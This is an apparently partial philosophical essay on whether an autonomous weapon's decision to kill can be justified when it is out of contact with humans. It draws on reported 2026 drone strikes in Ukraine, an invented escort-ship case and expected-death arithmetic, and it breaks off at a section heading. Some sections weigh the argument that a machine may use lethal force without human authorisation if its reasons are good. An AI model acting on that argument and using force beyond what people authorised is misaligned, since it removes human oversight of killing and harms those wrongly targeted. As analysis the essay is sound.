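# Whether a Machine's Decision to Kill Can Be Justified When No One Can Confirm It

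## The question, and two strikes that no one confirmed

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks had produced no binding rules by August 2026, when Small Wars Journal published *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*.

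A narrower question arises when a machine in command of weapons is out of contact, meaning that it cannot reach anyone with authority over the decision because its communications link has failed, is too slow, or was never fitted. A lethal command decision is a decision to use deadly force against a target, made by whoever directs the force rather than by someone carrying out a specific order. If the machine makes such a decision while out of contact, can that decision be justified? How should the machine judge it, and who answers for it afterwards?

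Two strikes that became public in the summer of 2026 come close to this situation but don't quite match it. The evidence is much better for one than for the other.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a small winged drone, a Molniya, to attack a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage say that it was to pick its own target on the last stretch of the flight, and that its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. Before reaching any, it failed to get round a building beside the station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three civilians killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia,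 a Russian drone attacked a gas station* gives the regional head's initial count from that day, which was two dead and nine injured, an eight-year-old boy among them.

The claim that no human chose the final target became widely known through a New York Times investigation of 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, cites as evidence that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module that costs a few hundred dollars, inside such drones. Its unencrypted data included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that experts interpreted as showing which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

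The recognition code suggests that the drone selected its own target. The missing antenna alone would not prove much, since a drone without one might be flying to fixed coordinates. Machine vision is already common in the last moments of drone attacks in this war, but in those attacks an operator picks the target before the drone locks on to it. With no link to an operator, nobody could have picked a tank for this drone while it was in the air.

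All of this comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. The accounts differ on where the computer came from. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, writes that officials pulled it from the debris of the drone that killed the three. The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza notes that the reporters saw and photographed modules from two drones, but that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own.

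However, reports of self-targeting Molniyas predate the three deaths. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported them over the city on 3 July, and Ukraine dates the Russian tests there to May, so nobody invented the category afterwards to explain the deaths. The claim that Russia was sending drones of this kind at the city looks well supported. This particular drone was likely one of them, but that conclusion rests more heavily on the word of officials.

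Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone did not select a victim either. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, it was looking for tanks, and the three people died because it steered badly.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

In the other case the targets were people. New Scientist reported it on 10 June 2026, about two years after the event. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described a test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to a set area near the front, cut their communications link, and went into what he called "Terminator mode", using onboard software to search for targets and attacking what they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as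 saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." He added that there was no video to watch either.

The claim that the drones killed anyone rests on inference. According to Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site, the developers say that destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found afterwards in the area where the drones had been working. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the toll at two or more. But soldiers were dying from many causes on that stretch of the front, so a body found there is weak evidence of which weapon killed the man, and weaker evidence of what he was doing when it hit him. He might have been advancing, lying wounded, or trying to surrender. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, no recording exists that could settle it.

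The whole account comes from one named man in the industry, Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal thinks it unlikely ever to do so. Officially, Kyiv fields no systems that choose and attack targets without a human. Kokhanovskyy's part in the test is also unclear. AVBrief describes the aircraft as his and adds that his company has not repeated the trial, but in PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* he says that his present company took no part, though he knows of the project at first hand. The test is plausible, given what the same technology was doing in 2026, but it remains a claim, and some of the headlines that announced the first autonomous killings of human beings overstated what was known.

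### What neither machine did

Even if both accounts are true in every detail, neither machine weighed whether it ought to kill. The Molniya compared what its camera showed with the kinds of object its makers had trained it to find. The quadcopters did something similar with whatever counted as a target inside their area. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, and a weapon that fits that description has no step at which a reason against killing could make a difference. People had already decided that whatever the drones found there should die when they marked out the area and launched them.

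So it would be odd to ask whether the quadcopters' decision was justified, much as it would be odd to ask this about a landmine. We can ask whether the people who launched the quadcopters were justified. The question makes sense for a machine only if it could consider reasons for and against firing, and could hold fire because of them.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon does not distinguish such systems from others, and was not meant to. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition, which required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood object that such a narrow definition let Britain disclaim autonomous weapons while leaving out most of what other people mean by the term. This seems a fair criticism of a general definition. But the narrow class is the one that matters here, because a machine that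 grasps what its commander is trying to achieve might also grasp that a particular strike would not serve that aim.

There is no public evidence that a machine of that sort controls weapons. But the idea is not remote, since general-purpose language models can already set out considerations for and against a course of action, however well or badly they do it. Yildirim recounts a public quarrel earlier in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, a company that makes such models. It allegedly began when Anthropic refused to let its systems be used in weapons that choose their final targets without a human.

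### The escort ship

Real cases are too murky to carry the argument, and they involve the wrong kind of machine. An invented one will do better.

A machine that is out of contact runs an escort ship guarding a supply ship. A fast boat approaches the supply ship. The boat may be about to attack, or it may be a fishing boat in a hurry, and the machine puts the chance of an attack at 60%. If the machine holds fire and the boat attacks, 10 sailors die. If it fires on a real attacker, all the sailors survive. If it fires and the boat is harmless, 4 fishermen die. These figures leave out the deaths of attackers.

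| | The boat is attacking | The boat is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fires | No deaths in the count | 4 fishermen die |
| The machine holds fire | 10 sailors die | No deaths |

Leaving out the attackers is a simplification, and a reader who thinks their deaths should count can add them back. The 60% is the machine's own figure, and nothing in the story guarantees that the machine is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 60% of the claims to which it assigns 60% confidence turn out to be true.

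### Authorisation, confirmation and review

People who say that a human must be "in the loop" may have any of three things in mind.

Authorisation is permission to use force, given before the decision by someone entitled to give it. It can be narrow (sink that boat) or very wide (sink anything that comes within a mile of the supply ship). Confirmation is a judgement by someone with authority that a decision already taken is right. It can come before the strike, as when an officer looks at the machine's chosen target and agrees, or after it. Review is an examination of the decision after the strike by someone with the power to find fault and impose consequences. It may end in confirmation, a court martial, or an order to withdraw the machine from service.

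Both of the reported strikes had something like authorisation, if the people who launched the drones were entitled to launch them. The Russian operators chose the station, and whoever ran the Ukrainian test chose the area. No one confirmed the particular target in either case before the drone struck, because no one could see it.

Review is less simple. Ukrainian specialists learned a lot by taking Russian drones apart, but they have no power over the men who launched the drones, so their work was an investigation, not a review in this sense. Russia could hold a review, and it would know what the drone's makers had trained it to look for, though perhaps not what its camera showed in the last seconds. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that on jammed missions behind enemy lines, nobody can check what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. Small Wars Journal adds that weapons that fly with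 little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video to examine.

"No one can confirm it" may therefore describe two different problems. The escort ship is out of contact, so it cannot get confirmation before it fires, but someone may still confirm the decision a week later if the ship keeps good records. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar apparently sent back nothing, so no one can confirm their decisions even afterward.

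### What "justified" means

An act is justified if it is permissible given the reasons for and against it. An excused act is wrong, but the agent is not to blame for it. Suppose a lookout who has been awake for thirty hours misreads a clear signal and fires on a friendly boat. He may well have an excuse, but the shot was not justified, because the signal was clear.

Excuses may not apply to machines. To excuse someone is to free them from blame, and blame makes sense only for a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Whether any machine could be a moral agent is disputed. If the machine is not one, and the people behind it took every care, the fishermen's deaths might leave a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although it would be unfair to blame anyone. This differs from not knowing who is at fault, because even someone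 who knew all the facts would find no one to blame.

Whether a shot is justified can also depend on whether we judge it by the facts or by the evidence the machine had. Say the machine fires, and the boat turns out to have held four fishermen on their way home. Given the facts, the shot was not justified, because nobody was under threat. Given the machine's evidence, it may have been. Philosophers call these the fact-relative and evidence-relative senses of "justified". A reckless shot that happens to hit a real attacker can be justified in the fact-relative sense but not in the evidence-relative one.

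Whether a strike was justified in the evidence-relative sense depends on whose evidence is considered, and at what time. The operators who launched the Molniya knew, or could have known, that a petrol station in a city has people around it, but they could not know who would be standing near that wall. The drone had a camera pointing at the scene but had not been trained to give any weight to the people in it. Verdicts on the launch and the final dive would draw on different evidence, so they could differ.

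Some disagreements about excuse are really about whether permissibility depends on the facts alone or on the evidence. Two people could agree about every detail of what happened on the water, yet the one who goes by the facts will say that firing on the fishermen was wrong and then look for an excuse for someone, while the one who goes by the evidence may say that there was nothing to excuse.

The title question is also ambiguous. That a decision "can be justified" may mean that it can be permissible, or that someone can show it to be permissible by giving grounds that other people have reason to accept. The escort ship might fire on a boat that was full of explosives, with excellent evidence that it was, and then lose all its recordings in a fire. The shot may have been justified on both the facts and the evidence, but nobody will be able to show that it was.

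Two people can seem to disagree about the Ukrainian test when they may both be right. One objects that the strike cannot be justified, since nobody knows whom the drones hit. The other replies that enemy soldiers at the front are legitimate targets, whether or not anyone is watching. The objection is that no one can show the strike to be justified, and the reply is that it may have been justified anyway.

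Not every dispute can be resolved so easily. One might hold that whoever kills on behalf of others owes them an account of the killing, and that a killing is impermissible because no such account can be given. On this view, a decision is justified only if it can be shown to be justified, so a lost link or a missing recording counts against the killing itself. Anyone who rejects this view will regard the missing confirmation as a gap in what people know about the strike, which is regrettable and perhaps dangerous but has no bearing on whether the strike was right.

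People hold four views on the question. Some think a human must authorise the killing. Others say good reasons justify it, whoever endorses it. A third group denies that a machine's decision to kill can be justified at all. A fourth thinks that rules set beforehand and review afterwards can together replace confirmation.

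## The view that a human must authorise the killing

Suppose the escort ship fires and the boat turns out to have been full of explosives. The machine judged correctly, and 10 sailors are alive because it fired. Some people think the machine still acted wrongly unless a human with the right to authorise the shot had done so beforehand. In their view, accuracy cannot make up for the lack of human authorisation.

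How strict this view is depends on how broad a permission can be. If an admiral's order to sink anything that comes within a mile of the supply ship is enough, the machine can keep fighting for weeks without a radio. But it can never fire while out of contact if a human has to approve each target. The arguments for the view differ on how broad the permission can be.

### Standing

A soldier who shoots an enemy in war would be committing murder if he acted on his own account. The usual explanation for the difference is that he acts for a political community that has gone to war and commissioned him to fight. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas put the authority of a sovereign first among his conditions for a just war, arguing that a private person may not declare one. Just-war theorists now call this condition legitimate authority.

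The laws of war contain a similar idea. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, members of the armed forces have a right to take part in hostilities, and civilians generally do not. The law can therefore treat two people differently for killing the same military target. An occupier may try a farmer for murder if he shoots an enemy colonel, but it must treat a captured soldier who fired the same shot in uniform as a prisoner of war.

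Under the standing argument, the same applies to machines. A machine that decides for itself to sink a boat kills in a country's name, though nobody in that country has asked it to kill these people. Even if an admiral might have made the same decision, the machine usurps the authority to make it, much as a clever stranger would by walking into a courtroom and passing the correct sentence.

The courtroom example suggests that being right is sometimes not enough, but the escort ship is a harder case for the argument. A passer-by needs no official authority to shoot someone who is about to murder ten people. If the boat is attacking, the ship's shot looks like the same kind of defence. One could reply that a warship's shot, unlike a passer-by's, belongs to its state and might start a war. That is a serious worry in peacetime, but less of one during a war. The standing argument is therefore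 stronger against a machine that picks a headquarters to bomb than against one that protects a crew.

A second difficulty is that a commission remains valid when contact with headquarters is lost. A sergeant whose unit is cut off keeps his right to fight because he acts under orders he received earlier. If the admiral sent the machine to sea with orders to protect the supply ship, a defender of the argument has to explain why those orders don't give it the same right. Perhaps a machine cannot hold a commission, since no court martial could try it. But the argument then depends on a claim about what machines are, and the loss of contact has little to do with it.

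Joseph Raz's theory of authority might seem to help. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following that person's directives than by judging for himself. For example, a patient should follow a doctor's instructions because he is more likely to get well that way. The instructions also replace his own weighing of the medical reasons. If he treated them as one more consideration and then decided for himself, he would lose most of the benefit of having a doctor.

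On this account, the machine should obey an officer if obeying would make it right more often about which boats to sink. An officer who knows the local fishing fleet might well do better than a machine that can't get above 60%. But if the officer does worse, the account gives the machine no reason to defer to him about boats. The machine could even have authority over the officer on this account, if officers sank fewer fishing boats by following its advice.

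Raz's theory supports the argument better where many people have to act together. The machine might judge each boat superbly and still have no way of knowing that the two sides signed a ceasefire an hour ago. A standing order not to fire first could then lead it to act better than its own judgement would. This is a good reason to keep machines under orders, but only because the orders lead to better decisions overall, so it cannot show that a correct decision made without permission is a usurpation.

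Raz also allows that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Few people would let an expert choose their spouse. A defender of the standing argument could hold that killing in a country's name is such a matter, and that citizens should decide it, through people who answer to them, even if a machine would decide better. This may be the best version of the argument. But it depends on a claim about self-government that needs its own defence, and Raz's theory mainly supports deferring to better judges.

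### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, anyone who takes a life ought to understand what he is taking. The victim then at least dies by the decision of someone who could have seen his life as a reason to stop. If a machine matches a shape to a category and fires, nobody has considered that life at all. On this view, the victim is wronged even if he was a lawful target whom a human soldier would also have shot.

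*Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related argument that there are limits to how far people may properly systematise violence, and notes that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. That history is a reason to fear efficient killing, but it gives little reason to think that human authorisation is much of a safeguard, because people ordered and carried out those killings.

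Heller (2023) thinks the objection about moral judgement treats the machine too much like a person, since it assumes that an autonomous weapon "decides" to kill much as a human does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to him, denies that the objection depends on this assumption. One can hold that only a human can feel the moral weight of killing without thinking that machines decide as humans do. The worry is that a machine is taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement. The reply seems right. If the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar killed a man, the complaint is that no one made any decision about him, and one can make that complaint without assuming that the drones made one.

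Heller's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that critics of autonomous weapons have in mind an idealised human soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are often exhausted or terrified. A nineteen-year-old who fires at a movement in the dark may give no thought to the value of the life he is ending. One can reply that he, unlike the machine, is at least capable of such a thought. But it is hard to see how a capacity he doesn't use benefits the person he kills.

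Machines might also kill fewer innocent people. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that such weapons can make the use of force more ethical if they are designed responsibly and suitably controlled, and that banning them would be counterproductive. This is a forecast about good weapons used by experienced people, and it may prove wrong, but it is worth asking what would follow if it were right.

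Suppose that 100 fast boats approach supply ships in a war, and that 40 of them are harmless, with 4 fishermen aboard each. Human officers would mistakenly fire on 10 of the harmless boats, killing 40 fishermen, while machines would fire on 5, killing 20. Both would stop every real attack. An absolute rule against killing without a human decision would therefore lead to 20 more deaths, all among the people whose dignity the rule is supposed to protect. A fisherman who didn't know which boat he would be in would presumably prefer the machines, because they would halve his risk of being killed.

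A defender might point out that many people would object to a computer that convicted defendants, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do. So we seem to care who decides as well as how often they are wrong. But a defendant can speak, and the jury has to listen. The fishermen get no such hearing from an officer watching a dot on a radar screen. The dignity argument is more convincing at a checkpoint, where a soldier can look at the driver's face, than at a range of several miles.

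A more plausible view is that dignity is a strong reason against machine killing, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh. This answers the objection, but it means giving up the claim that a human must authorise the killing.

### Judgement

A third argument is that killing well requires working out what people intend, and machines are bad at this. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases this argument on his own worst decision as a platoon leader in the US Army Rangers.

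In August 2009 Ramos and his men were fighting in the mountains of Khowst, in Afghanistan, in a battle that would last twenty-seven hours. By the twentieth hour the platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and the American force on the ridge had already taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

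Ramos concludes that humans should keep decisions to kill. He gives the example of a child crouching by the roadside on a wrecked street, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to infer which it is. Software compares arrays of pixels with patterns it has learned, and Ramos does not expect more data or computing power to turn this into judgement.

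This is a much stronger claim than that present weapons are bad at interpreting people's behaviour, which few would dispute. General-purpose AI models can already describe a scene and guess what the people in it are doing. That may be only computation, but what matters to the child is how often the guess is right compared with a soldier's. We would have to measure that, because we can't infer it from the nature of computation.

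Ramos's story also counts against his conclusion. He had air support, radio contact and elite troops, but he was still wrong. All his information pointed the same way, so his decision may have been justified on his evidence, though not on the facts. A machine with the same information might well have fired too, but requiring a human to authorise the shot did not prevent the mistake.

Ramos concedes that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but only if some of the data conflicted with the conclusion people reached and nobody had noticed. In that case, at least part of the problem that day was in combining information, which machines may do better than people. He would accept such help as long as a human still makes the decision.

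One firefight cannot show whether humans or machines make more mistakes. The story is better evidence that humans can be held accountable, because within moments of the error a person could say that it was his and face the consequences. Accountability is a reason to want a human behind each decision to kill, but it does not depend on humans having good judgement, since a poor judge can also own up to a mistake. Requiring human approval does not guarantee any judgement either, because a supervisor may approve whatever the machine proposes without checking it.

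Ramos limits his argument to close combat on the ground and allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean. Even in open water, though, the escort ship's machine may detect the boat clearly and still be unable to determine what its crew intend to do. Better sensors might solve the problem if it is only clutter, but if machines cannot determine intent, his argument applies at sea as well.

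### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic relied on a version of the judgement argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. The department wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

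Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to show the judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it had not accepted. His objection rests on reliability and oversight, not on standing or dignity. A sufficiently reliable machine with proper guardrails would meet it, so Anthropic's position overlaps with the view that a human must authorise the killing only for now.

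In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two laws. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The escort ship case shows why someone might worry about this, since 10 sailors could die while the machine waits for permission.

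*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also held that it was for the president and the secretary of war to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". This resembles the standing argument applied to a company, in that Anthropic was not entitled to settle the matter even if it was right about the risks. But a rule about who decides what the armed forces may buy doesn't establish whether those people may leave the killing to a machine.

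On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Shells and mines

People have long killed without deciding about each victim. A gun crew that shells a wood at night doesn't know who is in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Requiring a human decision for every death would therefore prohibit much of ordinary warfare. Without that requirement, it is less clear what was wrong with the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, which searched an area that people had chosen.

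Showing that an autonomous drone is no worse than a landmine does little to justify it. Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, groups anti-personnel landmines with unrestricted submarine warfare and "signature" drone strikes, which target people because their behaviour fits a pattern. He finds the same risks in all three: less human control, trouble telling civilians from combatants, and difficulty holding anyone to account. Most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it.

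The shelling is a better example. A defender can say that the battery commander did decide about the people in the wood, though only as a group. He chose that wood, on that night, because he had some evidence of who was there. The laws of war forbid him to fire without aiming at a specific military objective, and he could have held fire if he had learned of a field hospital among the trees.

This answer seems fair, but it weakens the defender's requirement from a human decision about each victim to a human decision about a particular place and time, based on evidence about who is likely to be there. The quadcopters might meet this weaker requirement, because someone chose the area and launched them into it straight away, and the people on a heavily contested front line were probably mostly soldiers. Whether the escort ship meets it depends on its orders. The case is like shelling the wood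 if the admiral gave the orders this morning for one strait where he knows the traffic, but closer to laying a minefield if he gave them three months ago for an entire ocean.

So the objection defeats the demand that a human approve every target, at least for anyone who accepts the use of artillery. It does not defeat the looser demand that someone with authority must have had this sort of situation in mind when giving the order. An order can fit a situation more or less closely, and it is not obvious how close the fit must be.

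### Geneva, November 2026

Organisations that campaign for human control mostly ask for the looser kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, has argued for binding rules for years. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase can cover anything from approving each target to setting limits in advance.

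The ICRC's proposals are more definite. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). These bans would apparently allow a predictable weapon that attacks only objects, such as incoming missiles. If the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for propane tanks, the ban on targeting people might not have covered it, though the ban on unpredictable weapons might have.

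Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty, and warned on 12 November in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that civilians would be left dangerously exposed if states failed to act. This danger is a strong reason to regulate existing weapons. But the reason would weaken if machines came to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, so a campaigner who thinks human authorisation would be necessary even then also needs the standing or dignity argument.

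Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes their proposal for twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The proposal named no specific prohibitions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. However, a government can want a treaty because it fears its neighbour's drones, without believing that killing is always wrong unless a human has authorised it.

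The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished in the early hours of 21 November. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to do it.

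According to Jurist, a legal news service, they put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

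Both assessments are reasonable. The talks had never got even this far before, but the states most opposed to a treaty can still block one. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes Thöni as saying the next stage should determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The experts will therefore have to decide how specific a human's permission must be, and whether an order an admiral gave before the link failed still counts.

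## The view that good reasons justify the decision, whoever endorses it

Suppose the admiral's orders don't cover the fast boat, so the machine has to decide without anyone's permission. Some people think it may still fire if the reasons for firing are good enough, and that if they aren't, the admiral's approval wouldn't have made the shot right.

Supporters of this view argue that whether an act is justified depends on the reasons for and against it. Here those reasons include the lives of the sailors, the lives of the fishermen, and the chance that the boat is hostile. In their view, someone who confirms a decision is only reporting on those reasons. An officer who studies the radar and agrees that the machine should fire thinks the boat is a threat, but his agreement doesn't make it one. The reasons are the same without his report. So if the shot would have been justified with his confirmation,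 it is also justified when the link is down and he can't give it.

In law, an endorsement cannot make a wrong act right. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the defence of superior orders in 1948, holding that if an act done under orders is murder, "the production of the order will not make it any less so", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). But endorsement may still be necessary, just as drivers need a licence even though having one doesn't make it right to drive into a crowd.

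The argument is most open to challenge in its claim that endorsement only reports on reasons, because some endorsements create them. A patient's consent allows a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault, and news of a ceasefire with an order to respect it gives a captain a new reason to hold fire. These are closer to authorisation than to confirmation, since confirmation makes sense only if something besides the confirmer's judgement makes the decision right. So the argument works well against people who demand confirmation, but much less well against those who think that killing in a country's name requires authorisation.

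### Who confirms the confirmer?

If every lethal command decision needed confirmation from someone with authority before it could be justified, no shot would ever be justified, whether a machine or a soldier fired it. An officer who tells the machine to go ahead also makes a decision on which lives depend, so his decision would need confirmation from a colonel, the colonel's from a general, and so on without end. But if the officer's judgement needs no confirmation, some decisions to kill can be justified without it, and we need to know why the machine's can't be among them.

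One answer is that the officer judges better. That may be true, but if the machine ever became the better judge, this answer would count in its favour, as would Raz's account of authority.

Another reply is that the officer is entitled to have the last word, just as a supreme court ends the chain of appeals even though its judges can make mistakes. This ends the regress, but it relies on the officer's authority to decide, so it is the standing argument again and needs the same defence. The regress shows only that not every decision to kill can require confirmation.

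### The facts or the evidence

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "wrong". All three can give different answers in the same case. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* describes an example from a book by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which a doctor named Jill must choose among three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best for her patient, she believes B would be, and the evidence points to C.

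Belief alone is a poor standard for judging a machine's decision, because a machine whose makers had set it to be certain that every boat was hostile would then be justified in sinking all of them. The serious options are to judge the decision by the facts or by the evidence.

A different version of the case, which Frank Jackson published in 1991, is the standard argument for going by the evidence. Jill knows that drug B will partly cure her patient's skin complaint. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other is poison, but she can't tell which is which. If a full cure scores 10, a partial cure 8 and poisoning minus 1,000, then B scores 8, while A and C each have an expected score of half of 10 minus half of 1,000, or minus 495. Any conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe B, even though she knows it isn't the best drug.

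Someone who thinks that obligations depend only on the facts has to say that Jill acts wrongly and knows it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, points out that someone with this view could accept that, since a good doctor may knowingly do something wrong when each alternative might be much worse. The reviewer does not think the case is decisive, but finds it odd that Jill should have to think "I know this is wrong, but" as she hands over a harmless drug.

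The evidence also seems the better guide in practice, because the rule "Do what is best given the facts" doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the facts and has forty seconds to act. The facts still matter, since the agent is trying to find them out and the relatives of the dead will ask about them.

It is less clear which evidence should count. Zimmerman first held that all the agent's evidence counts. Holly Smith then described a doctor who has to act before he can work out what his evidence implies, and Zimmerman revised his view to count only conclusions the agent has actually and justifiably reached. Suppose the escort ship has recorded a radio call from the boat in which the skipper says, in a local dialect, that his throttle has jammed. If the machine hasn't yet translated the call, the revised view may permit it to fire. That seems too lenient if a translation would have taken a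 second.

The Nuremberg judges were stricter with generals, who could not use their failure to obtain complete information as a defence. It seems right to hold a machine to the same standard and judge its decision against whatever evidence it could have used in the time available.

If justification depends on the evidence, endorsement may do more than report on reasons. An officer's opinion is itself evidence, so his confirmation might justify a shot that the machine's evidence alone did not. The review of Zimmerman describes an extreme version, in which whatever a better-informed adviser recommends becomes the right thing to do for the person who trusts him.

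The conclusion still holds, though. Losing the link gives the machine no new information about the boat, so evidence that was good enough without the officer is still good enough. If the evidence was too weak, the shot is unjustified because of that weakness, not because nobody confirmed it. And if the link will be back in two minutes while the boat is ten minutes away, the machine should wait.

### Counting the deaths

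The expected number of deaths from an event is the number of people who would die if it happened, multiplied by the chance that it happens. The escort ship's machine calculates a 60% chance of an attack. If it fires, there is a 40% chance that it kills 4 fishermen, which comes to 1.6 expected deaths. If it holds fire, there is a 60% chance that 10 sailors die, which comes to 6.0.

Firing may still lead to fewer expected deaths even if the machine's 60% estimate of the chance of an attack is far too high, which is a serious possibility. Let *p* be the true chance. Firing then leads to 4(1 − *p*) expected deaths and holding fire leads to 10*p*, so firing does better whenever *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%.

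The threshold depends on which deaths we count and how much weight we give them. Suppose an attacking boat would also have four people aboard, who would live if the machine held fire, and we count their deaths in full. Firing then kills four people whoever is in the boat, and the threshold rises to 40%. Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. If killing one fisherman is as bad as letting two sailors die, and we again leave out the attackers' deaths, the threshold is 8/18, or about 44%. At a 60% probability of attack, killing would have to be 3.75 times as bad as letting die for holding fire to be as good as firing.

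The count so far also omits every option besides firing and holding fire. The machine could order the boat to turn away. If 90% of fishermen and 10% of attackers would obey, the chance that a boat that keeps coming is an attacker rises from 60% to about 93%. Or the escort ship, if it has no crew, could move into the boat's path. Suppose that 1 sailor on the supply ship would then die if the boat attacked, and that otherwise the ships would only lose an hour. The expected number of deaths would be 0.6, lower than for either firing or holding fire.

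Blocking the boat is like prescribing drug B. If the boat was an attacker, firing would have been better, and if it was a fishing boat, staying on course would have been better. So blocking is never the best choice given the facts, but given the evidence it is clearly better than shooting at once.

### When the target may be a civilian

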